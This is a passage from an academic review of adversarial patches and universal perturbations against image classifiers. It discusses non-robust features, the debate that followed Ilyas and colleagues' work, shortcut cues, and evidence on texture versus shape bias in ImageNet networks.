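*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model of the brain instead of recordings. It optimized an image to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. The predicted response was about four times as high as for a portrait photograph, which the paper calls a "super-stimulus" effect. The only natural comparisons were that portrait and a line drawing of a face, so the best-photograph objection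 applies even more strongly here than to the patch experiments. The result is also a model's prediction, and it does not establish that a person's face area would respond in the same way.

The researchers caution that the high response does not mean the model treats the image as a face "in any everyday sense". They think the optimization found an input that matches the model's tuning for faces better than photographs can. The same could be true of a toaster patch, since a classifier outputs "toaster" whether the patch exaggerates what toasters look like or raises the toaster score in some other way.

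## Non-robust features in patches

A patch could raise the toaster score with cues that have little to do with how toasters look to people. These cues may still be informative, since photographs may contain patterns that people overlook but that predict the label well, and training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that faint adversarial perturbations work by altering such patterns, which they call non-robust features.

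Ilyas and colleagues made a separate faint perturbation for each image and did not test patches. Later researchers repeated parts of the work with universal perturbations, which are closer to patches because one pattern has to work on many images.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if

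E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above 0, where E is the average over photographs x and their labels y. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. A feature is robustly useful if

E[inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above 0. Here Δ is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of those changes can produce for a given photograph. A non-robust feature is useful, but its worst-case average is below 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

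The classifier in this model multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and outputs the sign. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so it treats furriness and an invisible texture the same if they predict it equally well. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using features that a perturbation in Δ can reverse.

Neither formula refers to human vision, which affects the definitions only through the choice of Δ. In these experiments, Δ contains changes too faint for people to notice.

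### A slot detector under two sets of changes

Suppose a detector for toaster slots reads 8 on photographs of toasters and 1 on all others, and that half of the photographs show toasters. The average reading is 4.5, and every reading is 3.5 away from it, so the scaled feature is

f(x) = (reading − 4.5) / 3.5

The reading is +1 for toasters and −1 for everything else, which matches the labels perfectly. Suppose faint noise can move the reading by at most 1, while a patch can set it to 10 on any image.

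| Allowed changes | Worst reading on a toaster | Worst reading elsewhere | Average of y · f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint noise | 7 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Patch | 8 | 10 | −0.29 |

For the same photographs, the same detector is a robust feature if Δ contains only faint noise and a non-robust feature if Δ contains patches. The last average would be even lower if the patch could also cover a real toaster's slots.

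The reverse can happen too. Imagine a detector for a faint texture that fills the whole frame of every toaster photograph. It gives +1 at each position in those photographs and −1 at each position in others, its response at any position stays between −2 and 2, and the network averages over positions. Faint noise across the frame could reverse the texture everywhere, so the feature is non-robust. But a patch that covers 5% of another photograph could raise the average only from −1 to

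0.95 · (−1) + 0.05 · 2 = −0.85

and the feature would still point to the right class.

If Δ contains patches, a successful patch exploits non-robust features almost by definition, because it has changed the features that decide the label. A more informative question is whether faint noise could also reverse the features that patches rely on. The rest of this section therefore uses "non-robust" to mean non-robust to faint changes, unless patches are mentioned.

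### Training on wrong labels

To test whether faint perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph faintly until an ordinary network outputs "cat".
3. Store the changed photograph, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
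4. Train a new network only on such images, then test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited quirks of the original network, the new network would learn nothing about real cats. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a part of ImageNet regrouped into nine broad classes. On CIFAR-10, each image could change by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, that is a little over 2 steps per pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

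| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabeled, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabeled, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset. In the version with fixed targets, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "frog". The visible content then predicts the assigned label perfectly during training but gives the wrong answer on the test photographs. The new network still got 43.7% and 64.4% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations even though the visible content was an easy cue.

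The result also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data may learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on relabeled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these images.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new network might be learning faint traces of robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker can move it by only 0.1, which cannot change its sign, so the feature is robust. With random target classes, the feature is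 at first uncorrelated with the assigned labels, but the attack then moves it 0.1 toward the assigned label in every image. This raises the average of y · f (label times feature) from 0 to 0.1, and a network could learn from that small correlation.

To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabeled images, using ten simple features that he could prove were robust on CIFAR-10. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. The original experiment's comparable figure is 63.3%, although Goh cites 88%, which matches the result for the ImageNet subset. The 23.5% is a lower bound because more complex robust features could leak more.

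With fixed targets, Goh's classifier got only 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. In the example with cats and dogs, each cat is labeled "dog", but the attack can lower its feature only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature still indicates "cat". Goh concluded that the results with random targets should be interpreted with caution, but that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy with fixed targets. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the leak was a valid concern and said it was one of the main reasons they included fixed targets.

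In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained one ResNet18 as the target of the attack and ten more from different random starting weights. He changed each CIFAR-10 image so that the attacked network would output the target class while the other ten still output the correct one. The table compares his method with a standard attack of the same strength. Both methods used fixed target classes for training on the relabeled images.

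| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on test photographs after relabeled training | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy if the test labels are shifted in the same way | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on his relabeled images learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels, as expected if it learned nothing from the perturbations.

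Nakkiran also described a task whose data, in his view, have no non-robust features. The network must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand very large changes to an image, but tiny changes altered the output of a ResNet18 that had memorized the 10,000 training images. The ResNet18's weakness comes from fitting the wrong labels.

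Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs would therefore not make networks secure. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for the link between transfer and useful features, since his examples did not fool new networks and new networks learned nothing from them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the debate, observes that even the initial skeptics could not refute the experiment and largely replicated and extended it.

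Patch optimization resembles the standard attack more than Nakkiran's, because it follows the gradient toward the target class and has no term to keep the patch from fooling other networks. Patches may therefore contain both useful features and bugs. Pintor and colleagues' transfer results are consistent with such a mixture, since the target class was seldom the top prediction on networks not used in the optimization but sometimes reached the top ten.

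Another objection is to the definition itself, which Nakkiran calls "vacuous" because every dataset has non-robust features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) builds such a feature by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. In the slot example, this could be a unit that sums its responses to slots and to a pattern that never occurs in photographs. The unit predicts toasters because it responds to slots, and faint noise can reverse its prediction because it also responds to the pattern.

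Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that mixtures cannot explain the relabeling experiment. If the attack had changed only the useless part, the new network would have linked the visible feature to the wrong label and failed on the test photographs. Mixtures remain possible for patches. A patch that strongly excites a "slot" unit might do so through the pattern that never occurs in photographs, in which case we could learn little about slots from its effect.

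### Whether non-robust features are useful elsewhere

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides predicting labels. They used a dataset from Ilyas and colleagues other than the relabeled one. Each image in it comes from changing an unrelated starting image until a trained network's internal features for it match those for a given photograph. A network with ordinary training produces a "non-robust" dataset, whose images look like noise or like the starting image, while an adversarially trained network produces a "robust" dataset, whose images look more like the photograph.

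Li and colleagues trained networks on each dataset using ordinary training with labels and three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had tested both kinds with labels only and found almost equal scores, 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust features. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one training method rarely worked on networks trained with another. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a training method, more like a planted trigger than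 a property of the objects.

This weakens the idea that non-robust features capture something about cats or toasters in general. The result of the relabeled experiment still stands, because it tested only whether the features predict labels. The finding also matters less for patches that attack ImageNet classifiers. Those classifiers were trained with labels, so a patch can exploit a feature that would be useless for filling in missing parts of a picture.

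Li and colleagues also question the robust dataset. Networks trained on it withstood weaker attacks but had limited robustness against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and they had hardly any when trained without labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

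### Recognizable patterns in universal perturbations

The study closest to the patch question is *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021), though none of its measurements used patches. Park, Wei and colleagues grouped 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck", and trained a ResNet-18 on them. For each broad class, they optimized one faint pattern to make the network output that class for as many images as possible. They compared these universal perturbations with standard ones made for single images.

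When magnified, the standard perturbations looked like noise, but the universal ones contained dog and cat heads, birds, and outlines of cars. To find out which areas mattered, the researchers cut 64 random squares of 80 × 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each one alone. The squares with the highest attack success rates were also the easiest to recognize as the target class. When some squares had much larger pixel values than others, the researchers scaled them all to the same strength so that differences in strength would not explain the differences in success.

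The recognizable parts of these perturbations had most of the effect on the classifier. The evidence that people could recognize them is weaker, because the researchers judged this themselves and knew the target class.

The unrecognizable areas also mattered in perturbations with a limit on each pixel value. Blanking those areas or replacing them with copies of the strongest square lowered the attack success rate. The unrecognizable areas seem to help the recognizable parts in a way Park and colleagues could not identify.

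Universal perturbations also kept part of their effect when the researchers shifted them across the image, whereas standard ones fell to chance, 10%, after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues explain why. Let δ be the perturbation and T a shift. If δ works on nearly all images, it also works on a shifted photograph T(x), and

T(x) + δ = T(x + T⁻¹(δ))

If T is a shift, a network that mostly ignores shifts will treat T(x + T⁻¹(δ)) like x + T⁻¹(δ), so the perturbation shifted in the opposite direction must work on x. Patch training averages over positions, which produces this property more directly and also favors coarse patterns.

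### Recognizable but less useful for learning

Park and colleagues repeated the relabeled experiment with random target classes and found that recognizable perturbations taught a new network less than less recognizable ones did. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

| Dataset and limit on the perturbation | Standard perturbations | Universal perturbations |
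|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, limit on the total change | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet classes, limit on each pixel value | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The figures for universal perturbations are low even for a network that has learned very little, since a ResNet-18 whose internal features stay at their random starting values gets more than 30% right on the ImageNet classes. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG16, which suggests that they use fewer of the features that different networks share.

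The accuracy was so low that leakage of robust features could have explained all of it. Park and colleagues checked this for perturbations with a limit on each pixel value. When they used fixed target classes, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1% but remained above chance. They also trained linear classifiers on the relabeled images, using the internal features of existing networks. These classifiers reached 22.3% with features from an adversarially trained network and 36.9% with features from an ordinary one. Some leakage therefore occurs, but universal perturbations also contain a small amount of useful non-robust signal.

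They then varied K, the number of images used to optimize each perturbation. With K = 1, the perturbation is a standard one.

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognizable patterns became obvious only at about 64 images or more, but accuracy had already dropped to 34.3% at 16 images. A perturbation made from 16 or 32 images has thus lost much of its useful signal before it looks like its target, so recognizability itself is less likely to be the cause of the loss.

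Perturbations shared by two images may give lower accuracy because they have to divide their limited strength between the images. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the strength of the standard perturbations. Accuracy stayed high, at 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for full-strength perturbations shared by two images. Using more similar images did not help much. Perturbations optimized on a single broad class gave 23.9%, and those optimized on a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier, gave 27.1%.

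The recognizable patterns do not seem to be robust features, however. Amplifying a universal "bird" perturbation made for an ordinary network raised its success rate on ordinary networks, but an adversarially trained network did not react at any strength. A perturbation made for the adversarially trained network worked on both kinds. Park and colleagues suggest that networks may respond to faint cues that people can still understand, such as a bird head, so a non-robust feature is not necessarily invisible or meaningless.

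These results also complicate Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that five universal perturbations had little in common pixel by pixel. When Park and colleagues optimized several perturbations for "feline" from different starting points, the results looked alike to them, even with a penalty meant to make the perturbations differ. They argue that comparing pixels may be the wrong way to measure similarity. Two patches with different pixels could therefore still contain the same cue.

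### Why the results may differ for patches

The most important difference between a universal perturbation and a patch is contrast. An 80 × 80 square of the perturbation is about the size of a patch, but it can change each pixel only slightly. A patch can contain full-strength edges and colors, including the slots that would raise the detector's reading to 10. It may therefore rely on features that are robust to faint noise, which Park and colleagues' perturbations could barely alter.

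The 23.2% figure could therefore be too low for patches, because a clear picture of a bird would probably teach a network more about birds than a faint pattern does. It could also be too high, because if the same bold patch appears on every image labeled "bird", the new network can learn to recognize that patch and ignore the features it shares with real birds. Park and colleagues saw little sign of this problem with universal perturbations, since using more distinct perturbations improved accuracy only slightly.

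The most direct evidence on patches comes from Pintor and colleagues, who tested them on adversarially trained networks and found that the target class rarely reached the top ten predictions. Park and colleagues' amplified "bird" perturbation also failed on such a network. The patch results suggest that the patches work mostly through features that adversarial training discourages, even though they could have contained bold, robust ones. But the patches also transferred poorly to some ordinary networks, so differences between networks could explain part of the result.

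### Universal perturbations as dominant features

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) examined how a network responds to an image and a perturbation together. They treated the full list of logits as a description of what the network finds in its input. They ran the network on the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then measured the correlation between the lists, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

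To check the method, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, that photograph's logits correlated more strongly with the sum's logits than the other photograph's did.

Zhang and colleagues then made a universal perturbation that targets "sea lion" on VGG19. When they added it to a photograph, the logits of the combined image correlated more strongly with those of the perturbation alone than with those of the photograph alone, where the correlation was close to 0. With perturbations made for a single image, the photograph's logits correlated more strongly. The researchers conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that the images "behave like noise to them". The main analysis used one photograph and one target class.

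If photographs act only as noise, an attacker should be able to train a universal perturbation on almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained perturbations on ImageNet and three other collections, one of them of scenes. On GoogLeNet, the average success rate over eight target classes was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble photographs in some way. This may help explain why Pintor and colleagues needed only 20 background photographs to train patches that work on thousands.

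The results also bear on whether a patch succeeds by lowering other classes' scores. Zhang and colleagues compared an objective that raises only the target logit with one that also lowers the highest logit among the other classes. The second objective had a higher success rate on three of five networks and a lower one on the other two, with mostly small differences. A universal perturbation can therefore succeed without an objective that explicitly lowers other classes' scores, though it may still affect them.

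On close inspection, Zhang and colleagues noticed patterns resembling sea lions in the perturbations, but the features were specific to the network. The perturbations succeeded 49.6% to 82.9% of the time on the network used to optimize them, and less than 2% of the time on networks from a different family. Only the closely related VGG16 and VGG19 transferred well to each other, at 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other. A perturbation with sea lion patterns that fools VGG19 may therefore have almost no effect on GoogLeNet.

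In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) looked for perturbations that control a network without choosing a target class. They optimized a faint pattern so that the logits for the pattern plus any photograph would point in the same direction as those for the pattern alone. VGG19 classified the pattern alone as "common iguana" with 100% confidence, and gave the same label to 92.93% of photographs with the pattern added. The dominant classes of three other networks were "sock", "theater curtain" and "carton", with rates from 77.5% to 84.4%. The patterns looked like regular textures, and Ye and colleagues considered them meaningless compared with natural images.

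Patches may not dominate in the same way, because the network receives most of the original photograph unchanged. One could run the same analysis on patches by comparing the logits for a patch on a plain background with those for a patched scene. Some patches would probably fail this test, such as the disguised ones by Casper and colleagues that worked only inside photographs.

### Small pieces of visible features

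A non-robust feature might respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call such features entangled, because the small pattern comes with the larger one, and distinguish them from features that respond to accidents in a dataset. Faint noise can change the texture of the nose without changing the shape of the dog.

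To test for entangled features, researchers trained a network on relabeled images so that it would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested it on photographs altered so that, as far as possible, only features used by an adversarially trained network could predict the label. A network that had learned only accidental patterns in the dataset should do no better than chance on these photographs.

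On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random targets classified 21.4% to 23.4% of these test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With fixed targets, which control for leakage, accuracy fell to 11.1% to 14.3%. Fixed targets gave a clearer result on images from nine broad ImageNet classes, where accuracy was 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Relying on visible features lowers the network's score when targets are fixed, so Springer and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound on the contribution of entangled features. The scores do not rule out that accidental patterns in the dataset also matter.

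Entanglement could explain how one patch can contain both class imagery and non-robust features. An optimized patch has enough contrast to make a faint texture bold. If a network uses the grain of a dog's nose to recognize dogs, a patch might show that grain enlarged and repeated, and people might recognize it as part of a dog. The exaggerated grain would also resemble a supernormal stimulus, but nobody has measured such textures in patches.

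Springer and colleagues also found that targeted adversarial examples transferred much better when made with a slightly robust network than with an ordinary one. The best results came from a network trained against very faint changes, about an eighth of the size allowed in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. If the same holds for patches, optimizing them against slightly robust networks should make them transfer better and perhaps make them easier to recognize.

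### A relabeled experiment for patches

None of these studies ran the relabeled experiment with patches. A version based on Park and colleagues' design could work as follows:

1. Train a network on ten broad classes and optimize several hundred patches for each class, using different starting images.
2. Paste one of these patches into each training photograph at a random position, size and angle. Choose its class by a fixed rule, so that every dog gets a "cat" patch, for example.
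3. Keep the images for which the network outputs the patch's class, and give them that label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs without patches.

The fixed rule makes the rest of the photograph misleading, as in Ilyas and colleagues' stricter version. The large number of patches makes it harder for the new network to memorize each one. If the network does better than chance, the patches must share something with real photographs of their target classes. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have ignored the patches and learned the wrong labels for the dogs.

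Success would not show that the shared content is non-robust, because a patch might simply contain a clear picture of a cat. Ilyas and colleagues could conclude that their features were non-robust because their changes were too faint to alter robust features much. An experiment with patches would therefore need comparison groups. Small photographs of the target class would show how much a network can learn from ordinary class imagery in a patch. Arbitrary patterns assigned to each class would give a baseline, which should be close to zero because the patterns have no connection to the class.

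People who do not know the target classes could also try to guess which class each patch targets. The experimenter could then train one network on the patches that people guess correctly and another on the rest. If both networks did equally well on ordinary photographs, the patches would contain useful signals that people miss. If only the first did well, the useful content would probably be the class imagery. Flower patches like those of Doan and colleagues could go in the second group if people cannot guess their targets.

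## Shortcut cues that ImageNet models learn

People may fail to name a patch's target even when they can see everything in the patch. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass. A patch that targets "cow" in such a network might show a tuft of grass, which would give a person no reason to say "cow". Researchers call such cues shortcuts and have found many in ImageNet classifiers.

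### Shortcuts and non-robust features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. A standard test uses new images from the same source as the training images, so a network that uses a shortcut passes it, while one that has only memorized its training images fails. The shortcut can be detected only with images that differ systematically from the training set, such as cows on a beach.

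In their demonstration, each training image contained either a star or a moon. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned to classify by position and ignore shape. Either rule solves the training task, and nothing in the training images favors shape, the rule people would choose.

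A shortcut cue resembles a non-robust feature in that both predict the label and both can mislead the classifier. They fail for different reasons, though. A non-robust feature fails when someone alters an image within the allowed changes Δ, and a shortcut cue fails when the photographs come from different conditions. With Δ again limited to faint changes, a cue can have either weakness or both:

| Cue | Fails under new conditions | Faint changes can reverse it |
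|---|---|---|
| Faint noise added to all photographs of one class | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves behind a koala | Yes | No |
| Fine grain of a dog's nose | No | Yes |

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) added a barely visible mask of random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different mask for each class. The paper tested whether a network relied on the masks by putting each one on photographs of the opposite class. An attacker could exploit this reliance in a single photograph by subtracting one mask and adding the other, a change that would be about as hard to see as the masks.

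People can see the leaves behind a koala as easily as the network can. A photograph of leaves without a koala misleads the classifier, but a faint change can't put leaves into a photograph. By contrast, the grain of a dog's nose belongs to the dog in any scene, but faint noise can erase it. A blurry camera would erase it too, so the "No" in the last row holds only for changes of scene. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity when they write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

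They also argue that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. This applies to cues in the first row, but not to an attack on the grain of a dog's nose, where the network relies on a real part of the dog.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which two cues point to different classes. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They used style transfer, which keeps the outlines of one picture and gives it the surface of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and truck. The shape bias is

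shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the outline and n_texture the number that match the surface. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks, so a shape bias of 22.1% doesn't mean that ResNet-50 followed the texture in the other 77.9% of all images.

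To find out whether the texture bias came from the architecture or the training images, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which kept the outlines but made surface texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the correct label among its top five for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. Texture is therefore a shortcut, since it works on ImageNet's own test images but fails when surfaces change.

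If a classifier relies on texture, a patch against it should contain fur, skin or metal with no outline. The fire salamander patch of Metzen and colleagues fits this description. But in their cue-conflict study, Geirhos and colleagues define texture more broadly than most people would, as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere. A picture of many bottles side by side therefore counts as a "bottle texture", and they used such pictures for many of the man-made objects. By that definition, a patch filled with toaster slots would also be texture, even though each slot has a shape.

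### Small parts without their arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network could classify ImageNet images from small pieces alone. They modified a ResNet-50 so that each of its final responses depends on a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, BagNet, computes the evidence for every class in each square and averages it over the image to get the logits, so the relative positions of the squares don't affect the result.

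The BagNet's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of images when it used squares 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, when it used squares 17 pixels wide. A 17-pixel square covers less than 1% of a photograph 224 pixels wide. These results show that a network can do well on ImageNet using only small parts of an image, but not that ordinary networks use them in the same way.

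Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an ordinary network, on photographs scrambled by an algorithm that preserves local statistics. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images hard to recognize. They also blanked out separate squares of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up local evidence, blanking all the squares should have the same effect as the sum of blanking each one. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which combine information over larger distances.

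Brendel and Bethge also looked for the squares that gave the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these squares showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up like a trophy. For book jackets they showed text, so BagNets confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites. For grooms they showed the place where the suit meets the neck. An image of five unconnected bicycle wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

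A patch against a BagNet would work in much the same way in every scene, because any 33-pixel square wholly inside the patch contributes the same evidence whatever surrounds it. Optimizing the patch would therefore require little variety in backgrounds. But less than 1% of the possible 33-pixel squares in a photograph lie wholly inside a 50-pixel patch, and about 17% more overlap its edge. The patch would most easily outweigh the rest of the photograph by repeating the part that contributes the most evidence. The overall shape of an object larger than 33 pixels would add no evidence.

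That doesn't rule out complete objects, because a toaster drawn 30 pixels wide fits in a single square. LaVAN reports that some of its patches look like miniature versions of the target class, which is compatible with a network that uses only local parts. The remote control with too many buttons in Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images is closer to the expected repetition, but it fills the whole canvas. A tench patch that showed fingers would be the clearest sign of a local shortcut, but in a naming test the answer "a hand" would count as a failure to recognize the target.

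### The 2025 re-examination of texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer also copies color and pieces of outline from the texture image, so several cues favor the "texture" answer. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which favors the "texture" answer in networks that average evidence over positions. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have steered them toward shape.

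Other researchers support the first two points. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found images in which the two cues are not cleanly separated. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that shape-bias scores rise when the texture is removed from the background, even though the shape information stays the same. The scores therefore depend on more than how a network handles shape.

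Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed color by converting the photographs to gray. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept, alongside results from 20 people.

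| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

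Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The comparison between columns is weaker evidence than it seems, because the manipulations differ in strength. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further. They acknowledge that their manipulations reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

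The results on shuffled images are also consistent with the BagNet results. Each tile in a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so the borders between tiles cut through all but about 2% of a photograph's 33-pixel squares. A BagNet's accuracy would probably drop too, even though it doesn't use the arrangement of the squares at all.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as shape and what counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as shape, whereas the cue-conflict study counts a crowd of bottles as texture. Both views are compatible with older networks depending heavily on small local structures. The new results mainly undermine the claim that those structures are surfaces rather than pieces of contour. A patch against such a network could therefore contain short edges, corners or knobs as well as fur or chrome.

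The comparison between rows is more reliable, since every network was tested on the same altered images. ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with basic training and 62% with modern training, so the training method matters a great deal. A transformer was no better than a well-trained convolutional network, and CLIP came closest to people. Some of the gain may come from training that includes similar alterations, such as blanking out parts of the image.

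Texture may still be decisive for particular classes. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searched for small sets of spatial frequencies that let a network recognize a class when all other frequencies are removed. In a ten-class test, ResNet-50 had strong shortcuts for "airliner", "Siamese cat", "ox", "zebra" and "container ship". Different runs of the search found different frequencies, but the filtered images showed similar textures. The ox shortcut also seemed to help with Holstein cattle in a second dataset, so a test under new conditions can miss a shortcut if the cue is still present.

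### Why a texture-filled patch is weak evidence

A patch full of texture does not by itself show that the network is biased toward texture, because the patch's small size favors texture whatever the network relies on. A 50-pixel square can show salamander skin at about the scale of an ordinary photograph, but a whole salamander has to shrink to less than a quarter of the frame's width to fit. A network that uses shape when an animal fills the frame may respond only weakly to such a small outline. Texture also fills the square to its edges, while an outline leaves areas that add little to the score.

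A made-up example shows how little one learns from it. Suppose that 95% of patches against texture-biased networks are full of texture, and so are 80% of patches against networks that mainly use shape. Someone who at first considers the two kinds of network equally likely, and then sees a texture-filled patch, should raise the probability of texture bias only from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

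A patch that shows a complete object would be more informative. Under the same figures, 5% of searches against texture-biased networks and 20% of those against other networks produce such a patch, so the probability that the network uses shape should rise to 80% after one appears.

The real percentages are unknown, but researchers could estimate them by comparing patches made against an ordinary ResNet-50 with patches made against the ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, which has a much higher shape bias. If both sets of patches contained equal amounts of texture, the texture would reflect the patch format more than the network. Larger patches would also help, because they have more room for an outline.

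### Objects that appear with the class

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made feature visualizations for the class "dumbbell" and found that the dumbbells appeared with a weightlifter's arm attached. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They showed only a handful of pictures from one network and didn't test whether an arm alone would produce the label "dumbbell".

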